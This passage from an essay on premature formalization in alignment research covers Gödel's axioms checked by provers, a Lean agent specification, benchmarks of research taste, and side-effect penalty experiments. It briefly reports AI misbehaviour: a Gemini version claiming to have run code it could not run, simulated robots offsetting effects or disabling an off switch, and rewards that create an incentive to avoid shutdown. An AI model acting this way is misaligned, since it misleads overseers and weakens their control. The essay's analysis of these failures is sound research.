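A model could write any of the three in Lean, and Lean would accept it. If the researcher sees only one, followed by a checked proof that some system "never manipulates", they may commit to a theory of manipulation without considering the others. Feng and colleagues found that even in mathematics, GPT-6 Astra usually adopted one reading of an ambiguous statement without flagging it.

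The same assistant could also write all three definitions and the table in about a minute. Formalizing a concept this quickly can help people examine it or help them skip examining it, depending largely on what they ask for.

### A contradiction in Gödel's axioms

Formalizing a concept used to take so much effort that researchers had a reason to keep the first definition that seemed to work. If a definition and its basic theorems take only an afternoon, researchers can try ten, check each for contradictions, and discard most without losing much. Philosophers have already used automated provers this way, most famously on Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God.

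Gödel's 1970 manuscript uses a logic with symbols for "necessarily" and "possibly". He took the idea of a "positive" property as basic and wrote axioms for it. For every property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both. Anything that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive. A God-like being has every positive property, and necessary existence is one of them. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2016), in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, reported that these axioms contradict one another. An automated prover named Leo-II had found the problem, which comes from Gödel's definition of an essence:

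1. A property is an essence of a thing if it necessarily implies every property the thing has. Gödel's definition doesn't require the thing to have the essence itself.
2. Nothing can have the property of being different from itself. This property therefore implies every other property, because there are no cases in which the implication could fail. By Gödel's definition, it is an essence of everything.
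3. A thing exists necessarily if, for each of its essences, something must have that essence. Nothing can be different from itself, so nothing can exist necessarily.
4. An impossible property implies its own negation. If it were positive, its negation would be positive too, which the axioms forbid. So necessary existence isn't positive, but Gödel's axioms state that it is.

The off-button condition that nobody could meet had the same flaw. Dana Scott's 1972 version of the argument removes the contradiction by adding the missing requirement that a thing must have its own essence, though Scott didn't know about the contradiction.

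In *Odifreddi* (2022), a mailing-list exchange, Timothy Chow called the inconsistency in Gödel's axioms a "minor, fixable bug", and Benzmüller replied that as far as he knew nobody had reported it before Leo-II found it. Both points are fair. The repair takes one clause, but Gödel's original derivation established nothing, because inconsistent axioms prove every statement, including that God doesn't exist.

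Provers can also show that a premise is unnecessary. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2019) describes how Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta reconstructed Anselm's argument for God's existence from three premises, then used a prover to find that one of them was enough. Someone who rejects the conclusion then knows which premise to dispute.

This kind of checking is now very fast. In *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, Benzmüller (2026) turns the argument and its variants into 294 theorems and 45 statements that earlier work had refuted or left open. Together, six automated provers prove 227 of the theorems within ten seconds each and five more within a minute, but they prove none of the 45 other statements.

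Benzmüller describes the method behind the original work as a loop. A researcher gives a conjecture to automated provers and to a model finder, a program that looks for a situation in which the axioms are true and the conjecture is false. Either result helps the researcher choose the next question. Lean's core includes neither tool, so his Lean version only re-proves what had already been discovered. Someone exploring a concept therefore needs these tools as well as a proof assistant.

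The mathematician Alex Kontorovich describes a similar experience with number theory in *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025). He gave AlphaProof the intermediate statements of a planned proof, and it disproved "embarrassingly many" of them. He could usually see quickly which assumption he had left out.

### What the search can't find

Removing a contradiction doesn't make a theory adequate. Scott's axioms still imply modal collapse, which means that everything true is necessarily true. If it rained in Paris this morning, that would mean it couldn't have failed to rain. Most people would take this as a reason to reject the axioms, but somebody has to make that judgment, because a prover can only derive the consequence.

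A model finder also searches only within the vocabulary it is given. Suppose the rule is that an agent must shut down when told to, and a researcher conjectures that operators can therefore stop everything the agent is doing. If the formal language allows several machines, a model finder could quickly return a counterexample in which the original stops and a copy continues. If the language has only one machine that is either on or off, the search would find no counterexample, and an inattentive researcher, who was already likely to overlook copies, might mistake that for support.

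Fast search therefore suits researchers who know roughly what could go wrong and want to check many combinations of it. It could have shown in seconds that the overly broad definition of resisting shutdown counts good work as resistance, if someone had included "doing the job well" among the possible actions. The successes so far come from philosophy and mathematics, so we can only infer how much this would speed up alignment theory.

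### Definitions on demand

The AI safety researcher Sahil would go further than comparing definitions. Under his proposal, "live theory", AI systems would produce formal structure for each situation as people need it, instead of researchers settling on one theory for every situation.

People apply an ordinary general theory by filling in its variables. Expected utility theory, for example, leaves the utility function unspecified, but the rest of its structure is the same for a coffee robot and a hospital administrator. In live theory, researchers would exchange something less fixed, such as a description of an idea's purpose with examples and warnings, and an AI system would turn it into definitions that fit the case. Sahil compares this to publishing a prompt instead of an essay, so that each reader receives a version written for them. He distinguishes live theory from autoformalization,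 which turns a given text into one fixed formal text.

Applied to shutdown, this might produce one definition for a warehouse robot, covering its motors and batteries, and another for a software agent, covering copies on other servers. No definition would be permanent, so nobody would have to keep an inadequate one because theorems depend on it. For a similar reason, Rodrik advises keeping a collection of economic models and choosing among them, although his models stay the same from one use to the next.

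The main objection is that the central terms of live theory are vague. Sahil says AI infrastructure should have "sensitivity", and one sympathetic reader asked what exactly that is. He uses the word to mean that something's meaning prompts a responsive and caring action. He accepts that there may be no single formal definition and hopes for a "live" one. Another reader pointed out that a misaligned AI could be extremely responsive to context in pursuit of its own goals. Sahil answered that such a system would be insensitive to other people's goals. But this makes sensitivity good by definition and doesn't help anyone recognize it in a particular system.

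A defender could say that demanding a precise definition at this stage is the mistake live theory is meant to avoid. That would be a reasonable answer for a while, but the proposal also has practical drawbacks. A theorem about the warehouse robot's version of shutdown does not apply to the software agent's version, so results would accumulate slowly. Someone would also have to check each new definition or trust the system that wrote it. The unnoticed choice among meanings of "manipulation" would then happen with each new definition instead of once.

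### When output outruns review

The Agent Manifesto Project has written a set of principles for AI agents as a Lean specification. The principles include that an agent's sessions end, that its working memory is finite, and that humans make the final decisions about resources. The project lists 55 axioms, 488 theorems and no uses of "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

The last number means that every theorem follows from the axioms. It doesn't show whether the axioms are true, because Lean accepts axioms without proof. An author can always remove a gap in a proof by declaring the unproved statement an axiom. The specification describes its basic axioms as "undeniable, technology-independent facts", but one of them is the principle that humans have final authority, which it elsewhere classifies as an agreement with humans. An agent that ignored its operators would make the principle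 false.

Several of the most important terms are also undefined. The specification declares "risk exposure" and "trust level" as functions that assign a whole number to an agent in a given state of the world, but it doesn't define what the numbers measure. If someone replaced "risk exposure" with "electricity bill" throughout, Lean would still accept all the proofs. Undefined terms are normal in mathematics, and Gödel's "positive" was one too, but the theorems then apply to anything that satisfies the axioms. A reader who wants to know about actual risk needs a separate argument that actual risk satisfies them.

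Lean doesn't check whether an axiom captures the intended idea, and the documentation records a repair to one that didn't. The axiom was supposed to connect two possible states of the world with the outputs an agent produced in them, but an earlier version mentioned the states and the outputs without linking them. The documentation is also inconsistent about four of the project's six "boundary conditions". For example, the overview lists the fourth as awareness of the limits of knowledge, but the detailed text lists it as the agent's action space. A reader can find these problems in an hour or so, but not from the counts of axioms and theorems.

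One project can't show how common such problems are, but there are reasons to expect more of them. An AI system that revises its work until Lean accepts it has no incentive to define trust carefully, because declaring trust an unexplained number compiles immediately, while a serious definition might fail many times. The result also looks finished, with consistent notation and complete proofs, before anyone has discussed whether trust is a single quantity. Romer complained of "mathiness" when economists connected words and symbols this loosely, even though they had to write the mathematics themselves, which an AI system can now do for them.

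Kontorovich wouldn't rely on an AI system that wrote 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct, because he would have to check all 100 to find the bad one. He would rather have ten papers a year with formal proofs, as long as he could read the formal statements well enough to confirm that they matched what he wanted. Alignment researchers would have to check more than that, since a statement can match exactly what its author wanted and still be inadequate. If a model wrote ten definitions a day and a careful review took a week, one reviewer would have examined about four of the 300 definitions written after 30 days. In Garg's economics library, people had reviewed 10 of 293 statements.

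Faster output can also cause lock-in sooner. In the first version of Arthur's model, a researcher who prefers formalism B gets 10 from B and 8 from A when neither has any users. Suppose an AI system writes as many lemmas for A over a weekend as 30 earlier users would have contributed. A is now worth 8 + 0.1 × 30 = 11 to this researcher, so they and every later researcher will choose it, though nobody has yet compared the two formalisms. If someone asks for the same work on B, B is worth 13 and the researcher chooses it. The work on B takes no longer than the work on A, but someone has to know that B exists and think it worth developing.

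### Evidence from alignment research

In a 2026 online discussion, John Wentworth described using language models in his work with David Lorell, who tries to hand one a task about once a day. Wentworth said the models were most useful as a better search engine, when some known fact was relevant and they could find it. They occasionally completed a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple, and in the preceding months they had begun to speed up coding dramatically. He found them almost always useless for anything novel, because they produced relevant-sounding words that didn't make sense together. According to a later reply, it was too early to judge the newest models, Fable and Sol, though both were better at what earlier models could already do fairly well.

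This is the experience of two people, and it no longer describes what models can prove. OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations was new and extremely difficult mathematics. But mathematicians had stated that problem, and then written the statement in Lean, before the proof existed. Wentworth and Lorell are looking for the right definitions of concepts such as "agent", and a model that can prove almost anything could still be poor at choosing what to prove.

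*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related ability, whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which the researcher was strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

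The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the proposal pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77%. To get that estimate, they took each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair and checked which proposal scored higher. In the 50 cases where a single other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

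Fable 5's 60% is weak evidence of any ability. It corresponds to 55 correct answers out of 92, and someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 4% of the time if the pairs were independent. Baig and colleagues also tested several models, which raises the chance that the best score was luck. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues suggest that when both proposals address the same question, models pay too much attention to how well each one answers it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

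A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the models nor the human raters, who had about ten minutes for each proposal, could have formed a considered opinion. The benchmark also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong. They agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion, and discussion and the confidence filter raised this to 68%. All the proposals were for empirical work. Researchers would probably agree even less about competing definitions of "agent", and models would probably be no better at choosing between them, but both are inferences from a different task.

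*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers similar evidence from much more data. It gave AI agents the literature of four research areas through 2025, asked them for proposals, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with the papers researchers in those areas published in 2026. The agents fell well short of matching the human communities. They were better at finding the directions researchers would take than at turning those directions into the concrete approaches researchers pursued. Formalizing an idea is one way to get from a direction to an approach. But matching what a community does next is an odd test for anyone worried about lock-in, since a community stuck with a bad definition will publish more papers about it.

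AI agents did very well when somebody else had defined the problem. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, repeatedly proposed a way to train a small model, ran the training for about half an hour, and received a score. Their best methods reduced all ten failures, and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models.

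For comparison, 28 experienced researchers worked for up to eight hours and submitted ideas for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy scores, which inflates it.

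They also deliberately left out tasks that are hard to supervise, in which a flawed human judgment could let an agent's mistakes pass. Every failure tested had an accepted benchmark, so people had already decided what each term meant. "Power seeking", for example, meant taking harmful actions or covertly acquiring things for a gratuitous advantage. This differs from Turner's POWER, which an agent can gain without harming anyone. The experiment shows that agents can reduce a behavior that people have defined, but it wasn't designed to test whether agents can find a better definition.

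One of its findings does bear on definitions, though. The agents normally had to improve three to five benchmarks for the same failure, and were scored on the geometric mean of the improvements. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one of two benchmarks and 10% on the other would score 30%, not 50%, and a method that made no progress on one benchmark would score zero. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the results didn't generalize. Apparently, optimizing for a single measure of deception teaches a model to do well on that measure, as Goodhart's law predicts, while several measures together are a better substitute for the concept. This is the best empirical support for having AI systems write several rival definitions, although it comes from benchmarks, not theorems.

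### Does use correct bad definitions?

These problems might matter less if people eventually corrected bad definitions. When Kontorovich discussed translation errors with Christian Szegedy, who led the development of an autoformalization agent called Gauss, Szegedy answered, "It doesn't matter if the formalized statements and definitions are wrong!" He thinks people will discover and correct the mistakes in a useful statement when they try to build on it, and that a useless one will do no harm because nobody will build on it.

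Kontorovich illustrates this with the fact that for any positive number ε there is a natural number N with 1/N < ε. Lean sets 1/0 equal to 0, so a careless version of this statement has a trivial proof in which N is 0. Suppose someone then uses it to prove that the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on approaches 0. They need 1/n to be at most 1/N whenever n is at least N, but this fails when N is 0. They can't finish the proof, so they go back and add the requirement that N be positive.

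Mathematicians have often corrected definitions this way over longer periods. They first defined open sets using intervals on a line, then extended the idea to any space with distances, and finally found they didn't need distances. Kontorovich respects Szegedy's view but doesn't share it, and holds himself responsible for every formal statement he uses, including those a machine has translated. He also warns that AI systems can misreport their own checks. An experimental version of Gemini once wrote correct code to compute a property of a curve, couldn't run it because someone had accidentally disabled its tools, and reported a wrong answer as if it had run the code.

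Szegedy's argument is plausible for mathematics, where new theorems constantly depend on old ones. Alignment theory has far fewer theorems, and many of them concern a definition that only one small group uses. Its record so far is mixed. Soares and colleagues found the flaws in utility indifference almost immediately because they tried to break it themselves. The claim that advanced AI must have complete preferences lasted from Omohundro's 2007 paper to Thornley's 2023 essay, even though Aumann had shown in 1962 how to do without completeness. The many citations of that claim in those sixteen years did not test its assumptions.

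AI systems could supply some of the use that alignment definitions lack. They could try to derive absurd consequences from each new definition or apply it to hundreds of invented cases, and human researchers would only need to look at the surprising results. This would make alignment theory more like the mathematics Szegedy has in mind. But definitions of safe behavior will eventually be used mainly to decide whether to trust a powerful system, and these tests would not reproduce that use.

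The second half of his argument, that a useless mistake is harmless, seems wrong for alignment. A mistaken theorem about shutdown can influence people even if it leads to no further theorems. A company might cite it as a reason to deploy a system, and making that decision would not expose the error.

Definitions used in experiments probably get corrected more than those used only in proofs. Google DeepMind researchers could challenge Schlatter and colleagues' count of shutdown resistance because it came from real systems whose reasoning they could read. Critics have much less to examine when a definition exists only in a Lean file, even if it comes with many theorems.

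## How can a researcher tell whether a formalization is premature?

If deployment won't reliably expose a bad definition of safe behavior, researchers have to look for its flaws beforehand. The cases from decision theory, economics and alignment suggest six tests:

1. Collect clear cases and counterexamples before writing a definition. This detects definitions that cover too much or too little.
2. Write at least two rival definitions and find cases where they disagree. This detects choices that the author made without noticing.
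3. Weaken each assumption and see whether the theorem survives. This detects results that depend on a convenient feature of the model.
4. Ask someone who hasn't seen the original prose to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language. This detects misformalization.
5. Record what the definition omits. This makes the omissions harder to forget once people start proving theorems.
6. State in advance what result would make you drop the definition. This detects definitions that survive only because people have become attached to them or depend on them.

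This list combines six methods, each of which researchers have used in some form. Nobody has tested them as a set, for instance by checking whether people who use them choose better definitions. Avoiding side effects is a good concept to try them on, because researchers have proposed several definitions of it and published how those definitions failed.

### Clear cases of a side effect

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna described a side effect as an impact on the environment that an agent doesn't need in order to achieve its objective. Her example is a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. If the robot could have walked around the vase, breaking it is a side effect.

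Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast this with a robot making an omelette. The robot must break some eggs, so the broken eggs are an intended effect. Krakovna and colleagues also wanted a definition under which a hundred broken vases count as worse than one, and changes that people cause don't count against the robot.

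These cases rule out some simple definitions. A rule against doing anything irreversible would forbid making an omelette. A penalty that reaches its maximum whenever the robot can't restore the original situation is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. In one experiment, a robot had to push a box out of its way. It couldn't fully undo the push in either direction, but one direction left the box permanently stuck in a corner. The penalty was the same for both, so the robot took the shorter route and pushed the box into the corner.

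Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* use known cases similarly when they add easy statements with known answers. Wentworth's search for True Names also starts from many instances of a concept.

### A robot that puts the vase back

In 2018, a common approach was to subtract a penalty from the robot's reward. At each step the robot receives r − βd, where r is the reward for its task, d measures how far the current state is from some baseline, and β sets the strength of the penalty. One natural baseline is the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing since the start.

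Krakovna and colleagues tried this with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt, the robot gets a reward of 50 for taking it off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. To simplify their penalty, suppose that β is 1 and d is 1 on any step when the vase is intact in one case and broken in the other. If nobody touches the vase, it breaks on step 5. The robot can take it off the belt on step 2 and either leave it off or return it to the belt on step 4, in which case it breaks on step 7.

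If the robot leaves the vase safely off the belt, the vase differs from the baseline on steps 5 to 20, so the robot incurs a penalty of 16 and ends with 34. If it puts the vase back, the difference lasts only for steps 5 and 6, and the robot ends with 48. It therefore scores highest by rescuing the vase, collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break, a behavior researchers call offsetting.

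Changing the penalty's strength, β, doesn't help. Keeping the vase safe is worth 50 − 16β, putting it back is worth 50 − 2β, and doing nothing is worth 0. Putting it back is best for any β between 0 and 25, and doing nothing is best above that. In the original experiments, which used more elaborate measures of difference, several versions of the penalty produced the same behavior. A robot with no penalty scored 98% of the best possible performance, so the penalty caused the problem.

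There are two obvious alternatives. A starting-state baseline compares the world with how it was at the beginning. A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, and charges the robot once for all the later steps that the action changes:

| Baseline | Do nothing | Rescue the vase | Rescue it and put it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | −16 | 50 | 36 |
| Doing nothing from the start | 0 | 34 | 48 |
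| Stepwise | 0 | 34 | 20 |

With the stepwise baseline, taking the vase off the belt adds a penalty of 16 because it changes steps 5 to 20, and putting it back adds another 14 because it changes steps 7 to 20. Both alternatives make the robot keep the vase safe, but each fails in other situations.

The starting-state baseline fails in a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. The robot only has to reach a certain square, and can get there just as fast without touching the sushi. But an eaten dish is an irreversible change from the starting state, so the robot takes the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

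The stepwise baseline fails when the robot should undo the effects of its own actions. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), gives the example of a car that has to accelerate to reach its destination but will run a red light and hit a pedestrian unless it later brakes. The baseline penalizes the car for the accident as soon as it accelerates, whether or not it brakes. Hitting the pedestrian then becomes the default outcome, so the car gets no further penalty for doing it and would probably get one for stopping. Similarly, a robot that opens the front door on its way to the store has no reason to close it.

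### Where the definitions disagree

The vase and door examples show how the baselines differ. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that a robot should undo changes it made only as a means to its task, such as opening the door, but not the results the task was meant to achieve, such as an intact vase. Comparing the world with a baseline doesn't distinguish these two kinds of change.

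Krakovna suggested returning to the baseline in which the robot does nothing from the start, and rewarding the robot for every step on which the task remains done. If the robot in our example received a reward of 5 for each step with the vase off the belt, keeping it there would be worth 19 × 5 − 16 = 79, and putting it back only 2 × 5 − 2 = 8. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also make the robot ignore other damage, many tasks have no clear point of completion, and a robot that keeps receiving rewards has a new incentive to avoid shutdown. In 2021 they considered offsetting an unsolved problem.

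More recent benchmarks for AI agents define side effects without a baseline of inaction. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts any change to emails, calendars or support tickets that the user didn't authorize. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests for "harmful success", in which a coding agent completes a harmless request but also does damage, such as deleting unrelated files. These definitions also differ. If an agent asked to answer a customer's email also adds an accurate comment to an internal ticket, it has made an unauthorized change but may have harmed nobody.

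A small choice within a definition can change a result substantially. *Task Success Is Not Enough* tested 11 models on 201 tasks and found unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs. In 45 of the tasks the request was ambiguous, such as a request to forward an email from Alice when there are two with the same subject. The benchmark counts any change in these tasks as unauthorized until the agent has asked which one the user meant. These tasks also have no goal the agent could fail, so every run on them counts as successful. Among all successful runs, 12.8% included an unauthorized change, but the rate was 4.1% without the ambiguous tasks. Someone who thinks an assistant may sometimes make a reasonable guess would therefore conclude that current agents are much safer than the 12.8% figure suggests.

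### Weakening the assumptions

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for offsetting because it penalizes each of the robot's actions separately. But it assumes that doing nothing is safe. On a winding road, a car that does nothing will crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such a car could spill coffee on its seats without penalty, since the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

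A second assumption is that ordinary actions don't change much. In a chaotic environment, almost any movement eventually changes details such as the weather. Lindner and colleagues note that a robot able to predict these changes would receive a large penalty for everything it did. It would then do nothing, and weakening the penalty enough to let it act would also leave it free to cause real damage. The problem gets worse as the robot gets better at prediction, so a definition that works for a simple robot may fail for a very capable one.

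The penalty could also cover only losses instead of every difference. Rescuing a vase would then incur no penalty, and with some versions of this kind, the robot kept the vase safe even when the baseline was doing nothing from the start. In another experiment, the robot could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode early. With the same baseline, it disabled the switch when the penalty covered only losses and left it alone when the penalty covered all differences. Krakovna and colleagues' main measure, relative reachability, is the average reduction in how easily the robot can reach other states. With this baseline, every version of it failed at least one of the two experiments.

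### Reading the definition back

Someone who saw only the original formula might translate it as "the robot loses points whenever the world differs from how it would have been if the robot had done nothing". This translation lacks Krakovna's word "unnecessary" and makes clear that the robot loses points for saving a vase. Krakovna and colleagues knew this and relied on the task reward to outweigh the penalty for intended effects, but you can't tell that from the formula alone.

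*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it matters that the translator hasn't seen the original. Suppose a program is meant to sort a list, in the paper's example. If the formal specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Someone who has just read "sort a list" may not notice this, because they expect the specification to describe sorting.

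Like Garg's AI judges, their method has one model translate the specification without seeing the request and a second compare the translation with the request. They tested it on 3,234 examples in four formal languages, and their score was the average of the share of good specifications accepted and the share of bad ones rejected. The method scored 4.2 to 6.0 percentage points higher than a single model that saw both the specification and the request and had the same list of harmless rewordings. Letting the translator see the request lowered the score by 0.8 to 3.0 points.

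Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. In Lean, the method caught fewer bad specifications than the single model, 88.4% compared with 95.9%. When the second model also saw the specification, the advantage disappeared with the strongest model. So a blind translation is useful, but it can't replace other checks. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) adds that translating a formal statement into English and back can produce an equivalent statement even when both misrepresent the original.

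### Omissions and stopping rules

A list of what a side-effects measure leaves out should include what people value. In the comments on Krakovna's post, Stuart Armstrong pointed out that killing a pedestrian is bad, while making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Krakovna answered that killing a pedestrian removes more options, so a good measure would penalize it more. Koen Holtman doubted that counting options could settle how many pigeons or cats a vehicle may run over to avoid hitting a human. Krakovna agreed that researchers probably couldn't entirely avoid using information about what people value. Alex Turner, who developed a similar penalty, added that it would miss a vase breaking on the other side of the planet, because the loss wouldn't affect the robot's own options.

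Krakovna and colleagues published a list like this. It includes the crash on the winding road and the fact that people care more about some states than others. They also came close to stating in advance what would count as failure. Each of their simulated worlds had a score, hidden from the robot, for how well the robot did what the designers really wanted. But the same people designed the worlds and the penalty, and the red light example appeared two years later. In 2018 they could have added a rule to drop the stepwise baseline if it discouraged a robot from cleaning up after itself in an ordinary task. Under that rule, the open door example would have been enough to reject the baseline.

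Krakovna changed her recommendation in 2020 even without such a rule, when researchers generally considered the stepwise baseline the best choice. The first paper had also said it wasn't a complete solution. The definitions were early and flawed, but their authors were not committed to them, so this was not premature formalization.

### Does agent foundations need experiments?

Researchers who study side effects can test their definitions on simple simulated robots. In *Agent foundations*, Altair writes that he can't see how experiments would help with his work. He says that powerful agents don't exist yet, that creating one just to study it would be too dangerous, and that current models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand. He thinks he has enough information from decades of living among agents and needs better concepts to make sense of it. He also thinks people in Charles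 Babbage's time could have worked out the theory of computation without knowing about transistors.

Altair also wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters corrected him, and one noted that Turing had been working on the Entscheidungsproblem. The correction partly supports Altair's argument, because Turing ran no experiments and wasn't trying to help engineers, yet he found a definition they could use. It also weakens the argument, because Turing had an exact mathematical problem to solve, and researchers who want to define "agent" have nothing comparable.

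The essay's main critic answers that agents already exist, since researchers can study humans and run cheap experiments on current AI models. If a theory of agency applies to neither humans nor current models, the critic sees no reason to expect it to apply to the first powerful AI systems, which will probably be messy too. A good theory should identify which parts of human thinking resemble an ideal agent and which don't. Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared the field to string theory, whose subject matter also can't be tested by experiment.

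Altair replied that he does want testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and that he regularly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. After more than three years, he has no theory ready to test, and he expects it could take several more. Cole Wyeth gave an example of a possible test. He had predicted that language models, without extra training, could do reasonably well at predicting sequences from a distribution that favors the output of short programs. The prediction apparently held, though Wyeth called the evidence for the underlying theory loose.

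The critic had also quoted Richard Ngo's old warnings against treating intelligence like physics. Ngo replied that he had since changed his mind dramatically and now thinks researchers should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics.

The critic is right about finished theories. A definition of "agent" should give sensible answers when applied to people and existing models, and researchers can check that without a superintelligent system. Altair's reply is fair for someone who doesn't have a definition yet, but he could keep giving it indefinitely. It would be more convincing if he said which facts about human behavior his theory will have to explain, and when he would give up if it couldn't explain them.

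### An abstract theory in a working agent

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory from agent foundations that researchers have now tested in a small way. An ordinary Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis about its environment a probability and updates these probabilities as it learns. The strongest guarantees for this method assume that one of the hypotheses is true. But a real agent is part of the world and shares it with others that are just as complex, so its hypotheses can't include a complete description of the world. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some probabilities unspecified. It considers a set of possibilities, calculates how well each policy would do in the worst one for that policy, and chooses the policy with the best worst case.

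Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020. Six years later, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built an agent that uses it for simple one-step decisions (*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, 2026). They tested it on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in a transparent box and either $10 or nothing in a closed one. The agent took only the closed box whenever the predictor's accuracy, *a*, was above 55%. This is the best policy, because taking only the closed box earns 10*a* dollars on average and taking both earns 11 − 10*a*. But the agent was given the payoffs and the accuracy at the start, so it didn't have to learn anything.

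Their most informative experiment uses two slot-machine arms. One pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000. The reported results imply that this chance is 1% and that each run has 100 pulls. Regret is how much less the agent can expect to earn than someone who knew everything about the world:

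| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that assumes 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian that assumes 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian that assumes 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoids disaster without knowing how likely a risky world is, but its caution leads to high regret when the world is safe. An agent gets a regret of 39.6 by choosing the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

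The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage also depends on comparing it with a Bayesian agent that is almost certain of the wrong answer. If *q* is the probability of a risky world, the better arm is worth 0.7 − 10*q* per pull and the other is worth 0.3. A Bayesian agent that knew which arm was which would avoid the trap if it gave the risky world a probability above 4%. Infra-Bayesianism is also supposed to help agents whose hypotheses are all false, but in this experiment the Bayesian agent's hypotheses always included the true world, and only its probabilities were wrong.

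Aryal and colleagues say that their agent handles only a finite number of outcomes and a small number of hypotheses, and that they haven't extended it to multi-step decisions. The experiments therefore don't show that the theory describes powerful AI systems, but they do show that researchers can turn this kind of mathematics into a program and measure how much performance it loses by being cautious, which is part of what Altair's critics had asked for.

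### When to stay informal

Sometimes researchers don't yet know enough to write even a tentative definition. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann defend what they call pre-formal analysis. They accept that reasoning about things nobody has clearly observed or formalized requires caution, but they think it is crucial to start before severe risks appear.

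They give three reasons. First, nobody can formally verify that today's neural networks will behave as intended, so people have to rely more on informal analysis. Second, new abilities can emerge with little warning. Third, AI is developing quickly, partly because developers use AI to write code and design chips, so there may not be much time to prepare. To limit the vagueness, they explain many of their claims in long endnotes and base the analysis on one specific account of how developers might train a very capable system.

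An informal concept can be clear enough to test. One example is "situational awareness", a system's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances when it chooses actions. In one test, a version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of questions about topics such as its own architecture and training. The test is incomplete because a model could know these facts without using them to choose actions, but a reader can see that without a mathematical definition.

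Waiting too long to formalize an idea also causes problems. People can agree with a vague claim while understanding it differently, as they did with the reward hypothesis until Bowling and colleagues wrote down the conditions it needs. Engineers can't build a system to satisfy a requirement that nobody has made precise. If time to solve alignment is short, that is also a reason not to delay formalization.

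Researchers can reduce both risks by writing definitions early but limiting what depends on them. A company could use a rough definition of side effects to choose which of an agent's actions a person should review. If the definition is wrong, the reviewers will waste some time and miss some incidents, but they may notice the mistake. The company should demand much more evidence before using the same definition to decide that the agent no longer needs reviewers.
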